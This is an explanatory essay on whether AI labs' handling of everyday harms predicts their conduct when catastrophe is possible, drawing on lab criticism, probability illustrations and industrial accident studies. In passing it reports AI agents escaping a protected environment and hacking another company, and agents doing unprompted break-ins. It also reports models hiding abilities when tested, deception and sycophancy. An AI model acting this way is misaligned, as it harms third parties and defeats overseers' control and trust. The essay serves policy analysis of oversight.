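# Does an AI lab's handling of everyday harms predict its conduct when catastrophe is possible?

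## What is the inference, and who relies on it?

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most advanced AI systems. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX are all frontier labs. Their systems are general-purpose, so a single model can write an essay, repair a computer program or work through a long online task without step-by-step guidance. Their products already cause some harm, and several of their chief executives have warned that later systems could cause far greater harm. Nobody can yet observe how a lab would behave if its systems could do that much damage, so people look at how it behaves now. Many of them reason that a lab that is careless with the everyday harms of its current products will also be careless when its systems could cause a catastrophe.

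Everyday harms are harms from current AI products that are limited, and usually repairable, for society as a whole, such as fraud, leaks of private conversations, and nonconsensual sexual images. For the person affected, they can be grave and sometimes fatal. People who call these harms "low stakes" are comparing one death with thousands or millions, not suggesting that a death or the abuse of a child is minor.

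A catastrophic harm is mass death, damage on the scale of a national disaster, or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Terrorists might cause one by building a biological weapon with a model's help, or AI systems might cause one by acting against their developers' intentions and resisting correction. Because the definition depends on the size of the damage, the same kind of failure can be catastrophic in one case and not in another. In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The incident fell far short of a national disaster, but people also fear that AI systems could escape human control on a catastrophic scale.

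Specialists draw a similar line in a slightly different place. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, but keeps scams and non-consensual intimate images.

Labs have published special policies for catastrophic risks, called safety frameworks. Each one sets out which model capabilities the lab considers dangerous and what the lab will do when a model has them. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. They add that most such risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. Each framework is based on capability thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards.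 Safeguards are measures to prevent a model from being misused, being stolen or acting outside human control.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry, and cybersecurity. When OpenAI announced that version, it said that a model with "High" capability could widen existing routes to severe harm, and that one with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented routes. Models have now reached both thresholds. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI designated a model Critical for the first time because, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems. OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework a few weeks earlier, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and the rules are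 still changing.

### Who draws the inference

Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, drew this inference in a New York Times essay of October 2025, "I Led Product Safety at OpenAI. Don't Trust Its Claims About 'Erotica'". DT Next also ran the essay, as *Moral hazard*. Adler was responding to an announcement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had "mitigated" the mental health problems of some ChatGPT users and would therefore allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler's team had dealt with an earlier form of the problem, when a customer's role-playing game kept turning into sexual fantasy, some of it involving children. OpenAI then banned erotic uses altogether.

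Adler objected less to the erotica than to how little evidence Altman had offered that the risks were gone. OpenAI did publish figures that week on suicidal thoughts and psychosis among its users, but without the earlier figures needed to show whether anything had improved. Adler wanted regular public reports, perhaps every quarter.

The step from there to catastrophe rests on future dangers being harder to manage. Harm to users' mental health is "visible and measurable", Adler writes, whereas future dangers, such as AI systems that deceive people, are not. Some models can already detect when they are being tested and hide their abilities. Adler argues that a company that wants to build technology on which civilisation may depend "must show it can manage today's simpler risks first". He blames competition rather than bad intentions, and writes that he believes OpenAI wants its products to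 be safe. OpenAI's charter once warned against a race that left no time for safety, but in 2025 Altman responded to the rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek by promising to bring some releases forward. The Center for Humane Technology's *OpenAI's plans for "erotica" proves why trust isn't enough* also treats the essay as evidence of a structural problem that calls for laws.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who grades labs' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, also argues from easy to hard in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), but he starts from a case much closer to catastrophe. Until the spring of 2025, he writes, labs had said their models were not capable enough to be dangerous. Then, between May and August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (then the name of Musk's AI company) each said that its strongest model might help extremists make biological weapons.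 From then on, safety depended on the lab blocking dangerous answers to users and stopping criminals from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A thief who has the weights can switch off the other protections.

Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that they could block dangerous answers, but that Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing on the subject and xAI's claims were dubious. He was harsher about protection against theft. He thought level three on a five-level security scale from the think tank RAND was appropriate for the models of the day. Google DeepMind reported level two, and he guessed that OpenAI was slightly above that. Anthropic's claim would have been adequate if true, but the company had exempted many insiders from its standard shortly before it took effect.

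These were the easy problems. Protecting weights from governments and preventing harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, will be much harder, so he concludes that the labs' current performance "is concerning for future risks". He also makes one small inference from an everyday harm. To cast doubt on xAI's claim that it could keep its weights from thieves, he points out that on the day the company made it, news broke that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations.

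Four nonprofits brought the inference to court on 12 November 2026. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The nonprofits asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They say the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. The companies had not commented when the story appeared.

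Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* makes this inference. The plaintiffs list break-ins and other acts that AI agents carried out without being told to, and note that OpenAI took days to discover the July escape. They argue that today's systems already cause harm and are "the least capable they will ever be". They also argue that the companies do not fully understand these systems and cannot reliably control them, so the danger will grow with every gain in capability. To show how large the danger is, they cite the defendants' own statements, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. They also do not single out a careless lab. If the plaintiffs are right that nobody knows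 how to control these systems, a careful lab faces nearly as much danger as a careless one.

The three arguments differ greatly in how far they extrapolate. Adler goes a long way, from chatbots and mental health to the fate of civilisation. The plaintiffs go from small losses of control to large ones. Stein-Perlman stays mostly within catastrophic risk, so his argument would still stand even if a lab's treatment of lonely or suicidal users had no bearing on its handling of bioweapons.

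### The labs' answer

The main reply is that everyday mistakes are part of how a lab becomes safe. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. A lab could then prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI says it did in 2019 when it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model. The company now expects a long series of steadily more capable systems. On this view, a lab makes the next system safe by letting people use the present one and learning from what happens. OpenAI writes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because real use reveals threats that theory misses, gives society time to adapt, and brings out mistakes while the stakes are still low.

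If that is right, a count of everyday failures is a poor measure of a lab, because a lab that released nothing would have no failures and would know very little. A fairer measure would be whether a lab fixes what goes wrong and whether the same failure recurs. Labs also say they will be more careful about release as their models become more capable. In a Stanford talk transcribed by STVP (2024), an AI developer said that more capable models bring "a higher and higher bar" and will need even more gradual release. OpenAI expects it may have to restrict some future models to controlled settings or trusted users.

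Critics have challenged the premise that the steps are small. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that gradual release works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ greatly from their predecessors. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, adds that the public may encounter a harmful capability before the company has dealt with it. OpenAI concedes part of this in its own post, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

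Using this argument against the inference is also awkward, because the argument works only if experience with today's systems carries over to future ones. A lab that relies on it has accepted that the present is informative about the future, so it can dispute only what the present shows about the future.

The labs' other reply is that catastrophic risks have their own rules and staff. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a framework that addresses risks in proportion to their severity and keeps the most rigorous governance for critical threats. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies to its most advanced models, covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm. In 2025 OpenAI also moved persuasion, the risk that a model manipulates people's beliefs, out of its Preparedness Framework. It now handles that risk through its general rules for model behaviour, limits on political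 campaigning and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not convinced that persuasion falls short of severe harm. But the move shows that a lab can run two systems side by side, and a failure in one need not mean a failure in the other.

It is harder to say how separate the systems are in practice. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even a fully separate team works for the same executives, who decide how much weight to give its advice against a launch date.

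### Values, ability and honesty

People who draw the inference often combine three claims about a lab: that its conduct today shows what it values, what it is able to do, and whether its word can be trusted. An episode in Adler's essay shows that evidence for one of these may not be evidence for the others. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI released, and then withdrew, a version of ChatGPT that reinforced some users' delusions. The company later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Adler notes that such a test costs less than ten dollars in computing power. OpenAI may not have cared enough to run it, which would reflect its values, or nobody may have had the job of adding a well-known risk to the list of tests, which would reflect its ability. The episode offers little evidence about honesty, so Adler turns to the unsupported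 claim that problems had been "mitigated", and to apparently broken promises by Google DeepMind and OpenAI to release safety-test data before major launches.

The distinction between values, ability and honesty matters because they may not carry over to a catastrophe equally well. A lab might neglect small harms because its best people are busy with large ones, and then its record on small harms would be a misleading guide to its values. A lack of ability is more likely to persist, because a lab that fears a catastrophe may get more money and staff but still can't use a method of control that nobody has invented. On honesty, a lab that breaks a promise to publish test results has failed in more than an everyday matter, because such promises are already part of the safeguards against catastrophe.

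Most of the complaint concerns ability, but the plaintiffs also make a charge about values, alleging that the companies knowingly built dangerous technology (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, 2026). Stein-Perlman is interested in both ability and honesty. He thinks almost all of the risk lies in future models, and he studies current practice because it helps to show how far companies are "honest, transparent, and on track for safety". He also allows that conduct may change under pressure. He expects that everyone would notice how serious misuse was before it became catastrophic, and that companies could then stop offering their models widely.

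It is also easy to confuse a prediction with a demand. The prediction that a lab will behave badly needs evidence that labs which are careless now tend to be careless later. The demand that a lab first prove itself can rest solely on the size of the stakes and outsiders' inability to see inside the company. Adler's essay is mostly a demand that the labs "must demonstrate they are trustworthy in managing risks today". If everyday conduct turned out to reveal nothing about catastrophic risk, the prediction would lose its support, but the case for demanding some kind of proof would grow stronger, because the public would have lost one of its few ways to judge a lab from outside. Adler's particular test would be weaker, however, since a run of excellent quarterly reports on mental health would not show whether the lab could contain a deceptive model.

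Much of the dispute between labs and their critics is about who bears the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company's post on gradual release seemed to require "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before people may act on a concern. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI, as Nolan reported. The four nonprofits want the companies to bear the burden, and want development to stop in the meantime. A judge or a legislature could agree with them without forecasting how any particular lab would act in a crisis. That forecast needs separate evidence that conduct in small matters correlates with conduct in large ones.

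## When does conduct in small matters tell us anything about large ones?

Conduct in small matters can predict conduct in large ones if both depend on a lasting trait of the lab. For example, a lab with weak management may forget to test a chatbot for a known fault and may also guard a dangerous model poorly. The forgotten test is some reason to worry about the guarding, even though one failure doesn't cause the other. A trait that produces both kinds of failure is a common cause, and the tendency of conduct in one kind of situation to recur in another is carry-over.

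The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* gives a standard example of two geysers, about a mile apart, that erupt at irregular intervals but almost always together. An observer suspects that they share an underground source without seeing it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this reasoning precise in 1956, though it does not hold in every case and philosophers disagree about when it does.

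The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* includes among its conditions for a common cause that the two events become independent once the cause is taken into account. If a lab's management is the common cause of its conduct in small and large matters, outsiders who could inspect that management directly would gain nothing for their forecast from the lab's record with chatbots. People study that record because they cannot inspect the management. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors deep and secure access to non-public information about a lab's systems and practices.

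### How strong the connection can be

A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (perfect agreement), and is negative when one rises as the other falls. Let *a* be the correlation between a lab's underlying carefulness and its everyday conduct, and *b* the correlation between its carefulness and its high-stakes conduct. If carefulness is the only link between the two kinds of conduct, their correlation is *a* times *b*. *Basic Concepts of Fit* (Newsom, 2025) gives this rule for any two measures of a single factor.

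Suppose that *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured either for AI labs. The correlation between everyday and high-stakes conduct is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which is weak even though both links are fairly strong. Each kind of conduct would account for only 9% (0.30²) of the variation in the other. If both follow bell curves and someone picks two labs at random, the lab with better everyday conduct will also have better high-stakes conduct about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

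Other links would change the correlation. Pressure to launch quickly could cause both kinds of failure even in a well-managed lab, which would raise it. A fixed safety budget would lower it, because staff who work on preventing bioweapons cannot spend those hours on chatbots. Moving a lab's best people to the largest dangers could even push the correlation below zero. The weight *b* can also change. A regime change is a shift in incentives, attention, rules or decision-makers that makes past conduct a poor guide to future conduct. If the board or the government took over decisions in a crisis and *b* fell to 0.1, the correlation would drop to 0.06.

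Even a strong correlation would not establish what causes what. Newsom compares nine simple causal diagrams of three variables with known correlations, and three of the diagrams fit equally well. Two explanations would likewise fit AI labs equally well. Good management might produce good conduct everywhere, or a lab might learn from small harms how to handle large ones, as OpenAI says it does. The difference matters to a regulator, though not to someone who only wants a forecast. Forcing a lab to clean up its chatbots would make it safer at high stakes if the lab learned something useful from the work, but if good management is the cause, the lab could improve its chatbots and remain as badly run as before.

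### What a noisy record does to the forecast

Outsiders see a lab's everyday conduct only through lawsuits, leaks and news stories. A lab with many users will have more scandals than a small lab that takes the same care, and a secretive lab may look better than an open one. Statisticians describe the quality of such a record by its reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than error.

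Suppose the everyday record has a reliability of 0.5, so that half the variation between labs is noise. The observed correlation is then the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability, 0.30 × √0.5, or about 0.21. The record now accounts for only about 4.5% of the variation in high-stakes conduct. Averaging four equally good records with independent errors would raise the reliability to 0.8 and the correlation to about 0.27. But even perfect measurement would not raise the correlation above 0.30, because that is how strongly the labs' actual everyday conduct correlates with their high-stakes conduct.

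A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for outside judgments of companies. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies that rate firms on their environmental, social and governance record. Across 924 firms, the ratings of two agencies correlated at 0.54 on average, and at 0.38 for the pair that agreed least. Credit ratings, which address the much clearer question of whether a borrower will default, correlate at 0.99. More than half of the six agencies' disagreement came from measuring the same attribute in different ways, and most of the rest came from covering different attributes.

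The errors were also correlated. A firm that scored well with an agency in one category tended to score well with the same agency in the others, and this halo effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. The same could easily happen with AI labs. If one group of critics grades a lab on both its chatbots and its bioweapons safeguards, the two grades may agree because the critics like or dislike the lab.

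A noisy record can still be informative. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) estimated that noise made up more than 60% of such company ratings, but correcting for it more than doubled the estimated relationship between ratings and stock returns. They also warn that firms may "hit the target, but miss the point", for instance by appointing more women managers while continuing to mistreat women. Similarly, a lab that knows which everyday failures its critics count could improve its score without behaving better overall.

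### How much one lapse should count

Correlations describe a group of labs, so judging one lab from a single event calls for Bayes' rule, which shows how far evidence should change a belief. The rule uses the likelihood ratio, which here means how much more probable an observation is if a lab is careless about catastrophic risk than if it is careful. Real labs fall somewhere between the two. The percentages that follow are illustrative.

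Suppose a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless. Suppose also that careful labs neglect a certain small harm half the time, because they have more urgent work, and that careless labs neglect it 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 80/50, or 1.6, so if the lab neglects the harm, the probability that it is careful falls from 50% to about 38%. That is a reason for some concern, but many careful labs would have neglected it too.

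Now suppose the lab deceives a regulator, which 5% of careful labs and 40% of careless labs would do. The likelihood ratio is 8, and the probability that the lab is careful falls to about 11%. Even if the deception hurt nobody, it is stronger evidence because careful labs rarely deceive regulators.

Several small lapses can together be as strong evidence as one deception. Five separate lapses with a ratio of 1.6 each would bring the probability down to about 9%, slightly lower than one deception does. But if all five follow from one decision to understaff the team that handles complaints, they count for little more than one lapse. Good conduct counts too, though it seldom makes the news. On the same numbers, a lab that neglects two small harms and deals properly with a third ends up at 49%, almost exactly where it started.

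People seem to understand that a small act can reveal a lot. In *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms* (Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier, 2011), 81 adults chose between two candidates for chief executive. One wanted $2 million a year, and the other wanted $1 million a year plus a signing bonus worth $40,000. Participants preferred the cheaper candidate when the bonus was cash, but the more expensive one when it was a marble table. This second preference was stronger when the table was to have the candidate's portrait carved into it. Participants also rated asking for a table as more revealing of character than asking for a higher salary. *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier) describes another study, in which participants saw stronger evidence of bad character in a manager who mistreated only Black employees than in one who mistreated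 everybody, although the second had harmed far more people.

These experiments measured what people believe an act reveals, not whether executives who ask for marble tables run companies badly. Outrage at an AI lab may be a poor guide to how it will act in larger matters for the same reason. Even a rare act is no evidence of whether a lab is careful if careful and careless labs do it equally often, because the likelihood ratio is then 1.

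### When a lab may reasonably tolerate a small harm

Careful labs might neglect a small harm as often as half the time, because preventing it can mean giving up a larger benefit. Suppose a voice tool is worth $100 million a year to its users and makes $10 million of fraud possible, which banks can refund. A lab that cared only about the public might well release the tool and work on the fraud afterwards. Suppose another model is worth far more but has a one in a thousand chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, which can't be reversed. The same lab, using the same weighing of benefits and harms, would refuse to release this model. An observer who had seen only how the lab handled the fraud would have expected it to go ahead. A firm that spends on precaution in proportion to the possible damage would show the same pattern.

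A less flattering explanation is that good conduct brought too little benefit. Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022) model an agent that must make an effort to maintain its reputation while the value of that reputation rises and falls. When the value is low enough, the agent has a reason to stop. A lapse at such a time may therefore reflect the agent's incentives more than its character, and the agent may behave much better once its reputation is worth more. For AI labs this is only mildly reassuring, because the "stakes" in the model are the value of a reputation, not the number of people who might die. A lab may earn little credit for preparing against a disaster that the public does not expect.

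The cost-benefit defence covers only harms that a lab foresaw, weighed and accepted for the sake of benefits to other people. That excludes harms the lab never noticed and harms it could have prevented with little effort. OpenAI, for example, skipped a sycophancy test that would have been easy to run. If the lab gets the revenue and strangers bear the losses, the lab may be discounting other people's interests, and it could do the same with a catastrophe. The defence also doesn't cover lying about the harm afterwards, because people can accept a trade-off only if they know about it. A lab with a good case should be able to produce a written assessment from before the release.

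### Why good conduct often counts for less

Bad conduct usually changes people's opinions more than good conduct does. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* reviews two psychological explanations for this. People may do good deeds to manipulate others or because society encourages them, so an observer cannot tell whether the deeds reflect character. People are often especially sceptical of good deeds done in public, a reaction that Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025) study as "virtue discounting".

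Psychologists have proposed that bad conduct reveals more about a person's character than good conduct does, but that the reverse holds for competence. Skilled people sometimes fail, but unskilled people rarely succeed at something hard, so a success should reveal more than a failure. Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund (2017), in *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm*, tested both ideas by telling Swedish students about the ordinary behaviour of several fictional people, one behaviour at a time. Neither pattern appeared in any of the three experiments, and in one of them kind acts affected predictions of future behaviour more than cold ones did. This may be because the behaviour was mild, but people evidently do not always give more weight to bad conduct.

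Whether they should give it more weight depends on how often careful and careless labs behave in each way. The table uses the same invented percentages as before and adds an existing legal duty, such as filing a report. Each row starts again from even odds.

| What the lab does | Careful labs that do it | Careless labs that do it | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the lab is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
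| Neglects a small harm | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 38% |
| Deals with the small harm | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 71% |
| Deceives a regulator | 5% | 40% | 8 | 11% |
| Is truthful with the regulator | 95% | 60% | 0.63 | 61% |
| Files a report the law requires | 99% | 95% | 0.96 | 51% |
| Fails to file it | 1% | 5% | 5 | 17% |

Being truthful with a regulator is only weak evidence that a lab is careful, because most careless labs are truthful too, and filing a compulsory report is almost no evidence. Dealing with a small harm is stronger evidence because few careless labs do it. It raises the probability that a lab is careful by 21 points, while neglecting the harm lowers it by only 12. Critics who record only the harms a lab neglects may therefore be ignoring the better evidence.

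A good record can also be a strategy. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. Reliable behaviour builds a reputation, and in some situations the other agent gains by exploiting it. This complicates the sensible habit of testing people on small things first. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) finds that when two parties may have a large conflict of interest, the stakes between them rise over time. Starting small limits the damage from an early betrayal, but a patient and untrustworthy lab would also pass the early tests and wait to betray trust until it had most to gain.

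Good conduct is better evidence when a careless lab would lose too much by copying it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it backs down. For instance, a lab can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, or spend heavily on testing before anyone requires it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. A careless lab could make that announcement too, but it would find it much harder to keep the evaluators once they had found something that threatened a launch.

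### What each claim needs in order to carry over

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, which roughly match a lab's ability, values and honesty. Each could carry over from small matters to large ones, but under different conditions.

Values carry over from small matters to large ones only if the motive behind the small lapse still operates when the stakes rise. A lab that neglects lonely users because it puts speed ahead of other people's welfare could release a dangerous model early for the same reason. Self-interest might stop it, since a pandemic, unlike a fraud against strangers, could kill the lab's executives and their families. That protection is weakest when the lab's leaders think disaster is unlikely and expect to keep most of the gains.

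A lab's ability to handle small matters is evidence of its ability to handle large ones only if both require the same skill. OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had escaped in July 2026, and stopping a far more dangerous escape would also require a lab to notice what its own systems are doing. Failing to keep sexual content out of a role-playing game is weaker evidence about a lab's ability to guard against bioweapons, because different people with different tools may do that work. A lab that fails at the easy version of a task will probably fail at the hard version unless it improves, but success at the easy version may be little evidence that it can do the hard one. Labs do improve, so an old failure may no longer be good evidence once a lab has hired the right people.

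If a lab lies about small harms, outsiders have good reason to expect it to lie about large ones, provided the same leaders decide what to disclose and are at least as tempted to lie. They probably will be, since the truth about a dangerous model could cost them a launch worth billions of dollars. Honesty about small harms is weaker evidence, because the lab may not stay honest when it has more to lose. Dishonesty also makes it harder to judge a lab's values and ability, since much of the evidence comes from its own reports.

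In the illustrations, good everyday conduct is neither a necessary nor a sufficient sign that a lab is careful, though arguments about labs often treat it as one or the other. Half of the careful labs neglect the small harm and a fifth of the careless ones deal with it, so neither a single lapse nor good conduct proves which kind a lab is. Honesty towards regulators comes closer to being necessary, but 5% of careful labs still fail at it, which is why a deception leaves the probability that a lab is careful at 11% and not at zero.

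Good values and complete honesty together would not be enough either. Evan Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. *Who Can Say No?* recounts that he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. An employee has reason to keep quiet about this, so his admission is fairly good evidence of honesty. He was also saying directly that the company still lacks an ability it may need.

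## Do small accidents forecast disasters in other industries?

No AI lab has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can measure how well a lab's everyday conduct predicts one. Refineries, chemical plants, mines, airlines and nuclear power stations have long records of small and serious accidents, and researchers have compared the two. Many safety managers in these industries believed, and some still believe, that a workplace with few minor injuries is unlikely to have a disaster.

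### Heinrich's triangle

The belief goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated from accident records that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused no injury. These figures form a triangle when drawn with the rarest kind of accident at the top. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* gives the counts behind the ratio as 1,666 fatal or major injuries, 48,334 minor ones and about 500,000 accidents without injury. Nobody can check these counts, because Heinrich's original data are no longer accessible and the categories were vague.

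The ratio only describes how common each kind of accident is. Suppose that all the cuts in a factory come from the canteen's knives and all the deaths come from the boiler. There would still be many cuts for each death, but safer knives wouldn't prevent any of the deaths. Later writers also took the triangle to mean that minor and major accidents have the same causes, and that reducing the minor ones will reduce the major ones. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, cites the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who argues that many commentators misread the triangle as showing that minor accidents are precursors to major ones, meaning that they lie on the same causal path.

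Some current research still treats the triangle as predictive. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle* describes this as the general belief. The foundry study applies the ratio in reverse. It found only one sand-casting explosion in Chinese foundries after 2001, and infers from the triangle that a major accident has behind it 29 hidden accidents with minor injuries and 300 with no injuries. But a ratio from American industry in the 1920s, averaged over all types of accident, cannot show how many near misses precede an explosion of molten metal.

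### Personal safety and process safety

Engineers now distinguish personal safety from process safety, which an injury count combines. Personal safety means preventing frequent, limited injuries to workers, such as those from slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Process safety means preventing rare, large accidents such as explosions and toxic releases, and it depends on things like sound pipes, working alarms and correct operating procedures. Most workplace injuries and deaths come from personal hazards, as Hopkins points out, so injury statistics mainly show how well a company manages those.

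On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that raised the octane of petrol. They left a drain valve closed for more than three hours while liquid flowed into a tower. The liquid, normally about six and a half feet deep, reached 158 feet while a faulty instrument showed it below nine feet and falling. It then overflowed into a drum that vented into the open air. The vapour ignited, probably because of an idling pickup truck, and the explosions killed 15 people in and around temporary trailers. BP had placed some of the trailers within 121 feet of the drum.

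The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded that BP's executives had relied too much on injury statistics. Managers had tried to improve safety from 2002 onwards but concentrated on slips, trips, falls and vehicles while process safety kept deteriorating. BP also paid for an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine all five of its American refineries. In *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. "Skip" Bowman*, Bowman (2007) told Congress that the panel had found that BP had greatly improved its personal safety record but had wrongly taken the falling injury rate as a sign that process safety was acceptable, which led to "a false sense of confidence".

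BP had other evidence of danger. Almost every start-up of the unit since 2000 had involved abnormally high liquid levels, and BP had investigated none of them. Investigators knew of eight earlier releases of flammable vapour from the same drum, and the refinery had looked into only three. In 2004 the refinery had a $30 million fire and two other accidents that killed three people. Its safety plan for 2005 listed "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months" as a key risk. The fires and releases would have alarmed an outsider who studied them, even though injury rates made the company look as if it was getting safer.

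The pattern recurred five years later. On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP leased from Transocean. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Managers from both companies were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work. Yet the crew had briefly lost control of the well in March, when they were slow to notice fluid entering it. In December 2009, another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, had narrowly avoided a blowout under similar conditions. The presidential commission on the disaster found that Transocean had not adequately passed on the lessons.

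These cases show that a plant with a good injury record can still be very dangerous, but not how often this happens. Investigators study a company's injury record closely only after a major accident, so refineries with good records and no major accidents are left out. To find out whether injury rates predict major accidents, researchers need to compare plants that had such accidents with plants that did not.

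### What 1,086 chemical plants showed

Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2008), in *Linking OII and RMP data*, made that comparison for American plants that hold dangerous chemicals. They combined two government databases. One covers the occupational injuries and illnesses that employers report to the workplace safety regulator. The other covers the chemical accidents that facilities must report to the Environmental Protection Agency if they store more than a set quantity of any of 77 toxic or 63 flammable substances. The databases had no reliable common identifier, so the researchers matched facilities by name and address. Of the 15,219 facilities that had reported to the agency, they could link 1,086 to injury reports for 1996 to 2000. The linked facilities closely resembled unlinked facilities of the same kind.

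The researchers calculated each facility's yearly number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, which averaged 3.42. They then looked at two types of chemical accident: those that injured someone, and those that killed someone, damaged the environment, forced people to evacuate or shelter indoors, or destroyed at least $100,000 of property. Very few came close to the scale of Texas City, but they were process accidents, not slips or falls.

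In the raw figures, the 53 facilities with an accident of the second type averaged 2.62 injuries per 100 workers, 24% lower than the 3.46 at the 1,027 facilities without one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if high injury rates predicted serious chemical accidents. For accidents that injured people, the rates were nearly equal, at 3.36 for the 95 facilities that had one and 3.42 for the other 985.

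This does not mean that injuries protect a plant from explosions. Poultry processors have many injuries because people there do a lot of manual work, but they hold fairly small amounts of dangerous chemicals. Petrochemical plants hold a great deal and injure fewer workers. To compare like with like, Elliott and colleagues gave each facility a hazard score. For every listed chemical on the site, they divided the largest quantity held by the quantity at which the law required a report, took the logarithm to base 2, and added up the results:

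hazard score = sum of log₂(largest quantity held ÷ reporting threshold)

A plant with one chemical at eight times its threshold and another at twice its threshold would score 3 + 1 = 4. The score rises by one point if the amount of either chemical doubles, or if the plant adds another chemical at twice its threshold. Because the law sets lower thresholds for more dangerous substances, the score reflects both the size of the stock and how dangerous it is. Its correlation with the injury rate was −0.44, so the more hazardous plants tended to have lower injury rates.

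The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an event change with other factors. They allowed the relationship to follow a curve, in case injuries mattered only above a certain level. Among plants with the same hazard score, the odds of an accident that hurt someone seemed higher where the injury rate exceeded 10 per 100 workers, roughly three times the average. But if there were no real relationship, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong about 14% of the time (p = 0.14), and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The other serious accidents showed no consistent trend (p = 0.091).

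The results were similar within single industries. Among 335 food processors and 228 chemical manufacturers, the plants with the highest injury rates again appeared somewhat more likely to have an accident that injured people, but neither result was statistically significant (p = 0.13 and p = 0.46). Elliott and colleagues presented these adjusted effects as curves with wide margins of error and gave no single figure for their size.

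They tested two versions of the belief. The first was that good everyday safety is sufficient to prevent major accidents, so plants with low injury rates would have fewer of them. They found no support for this. The second was that good everyday safety is necessary but not sufficient, so plants with high injury rates would have more major accidents. They found limited support for this, from the plants with very high rates. Overall, they reported "only weak evidence" that everyday safety is a foundation for preventing major accidents.

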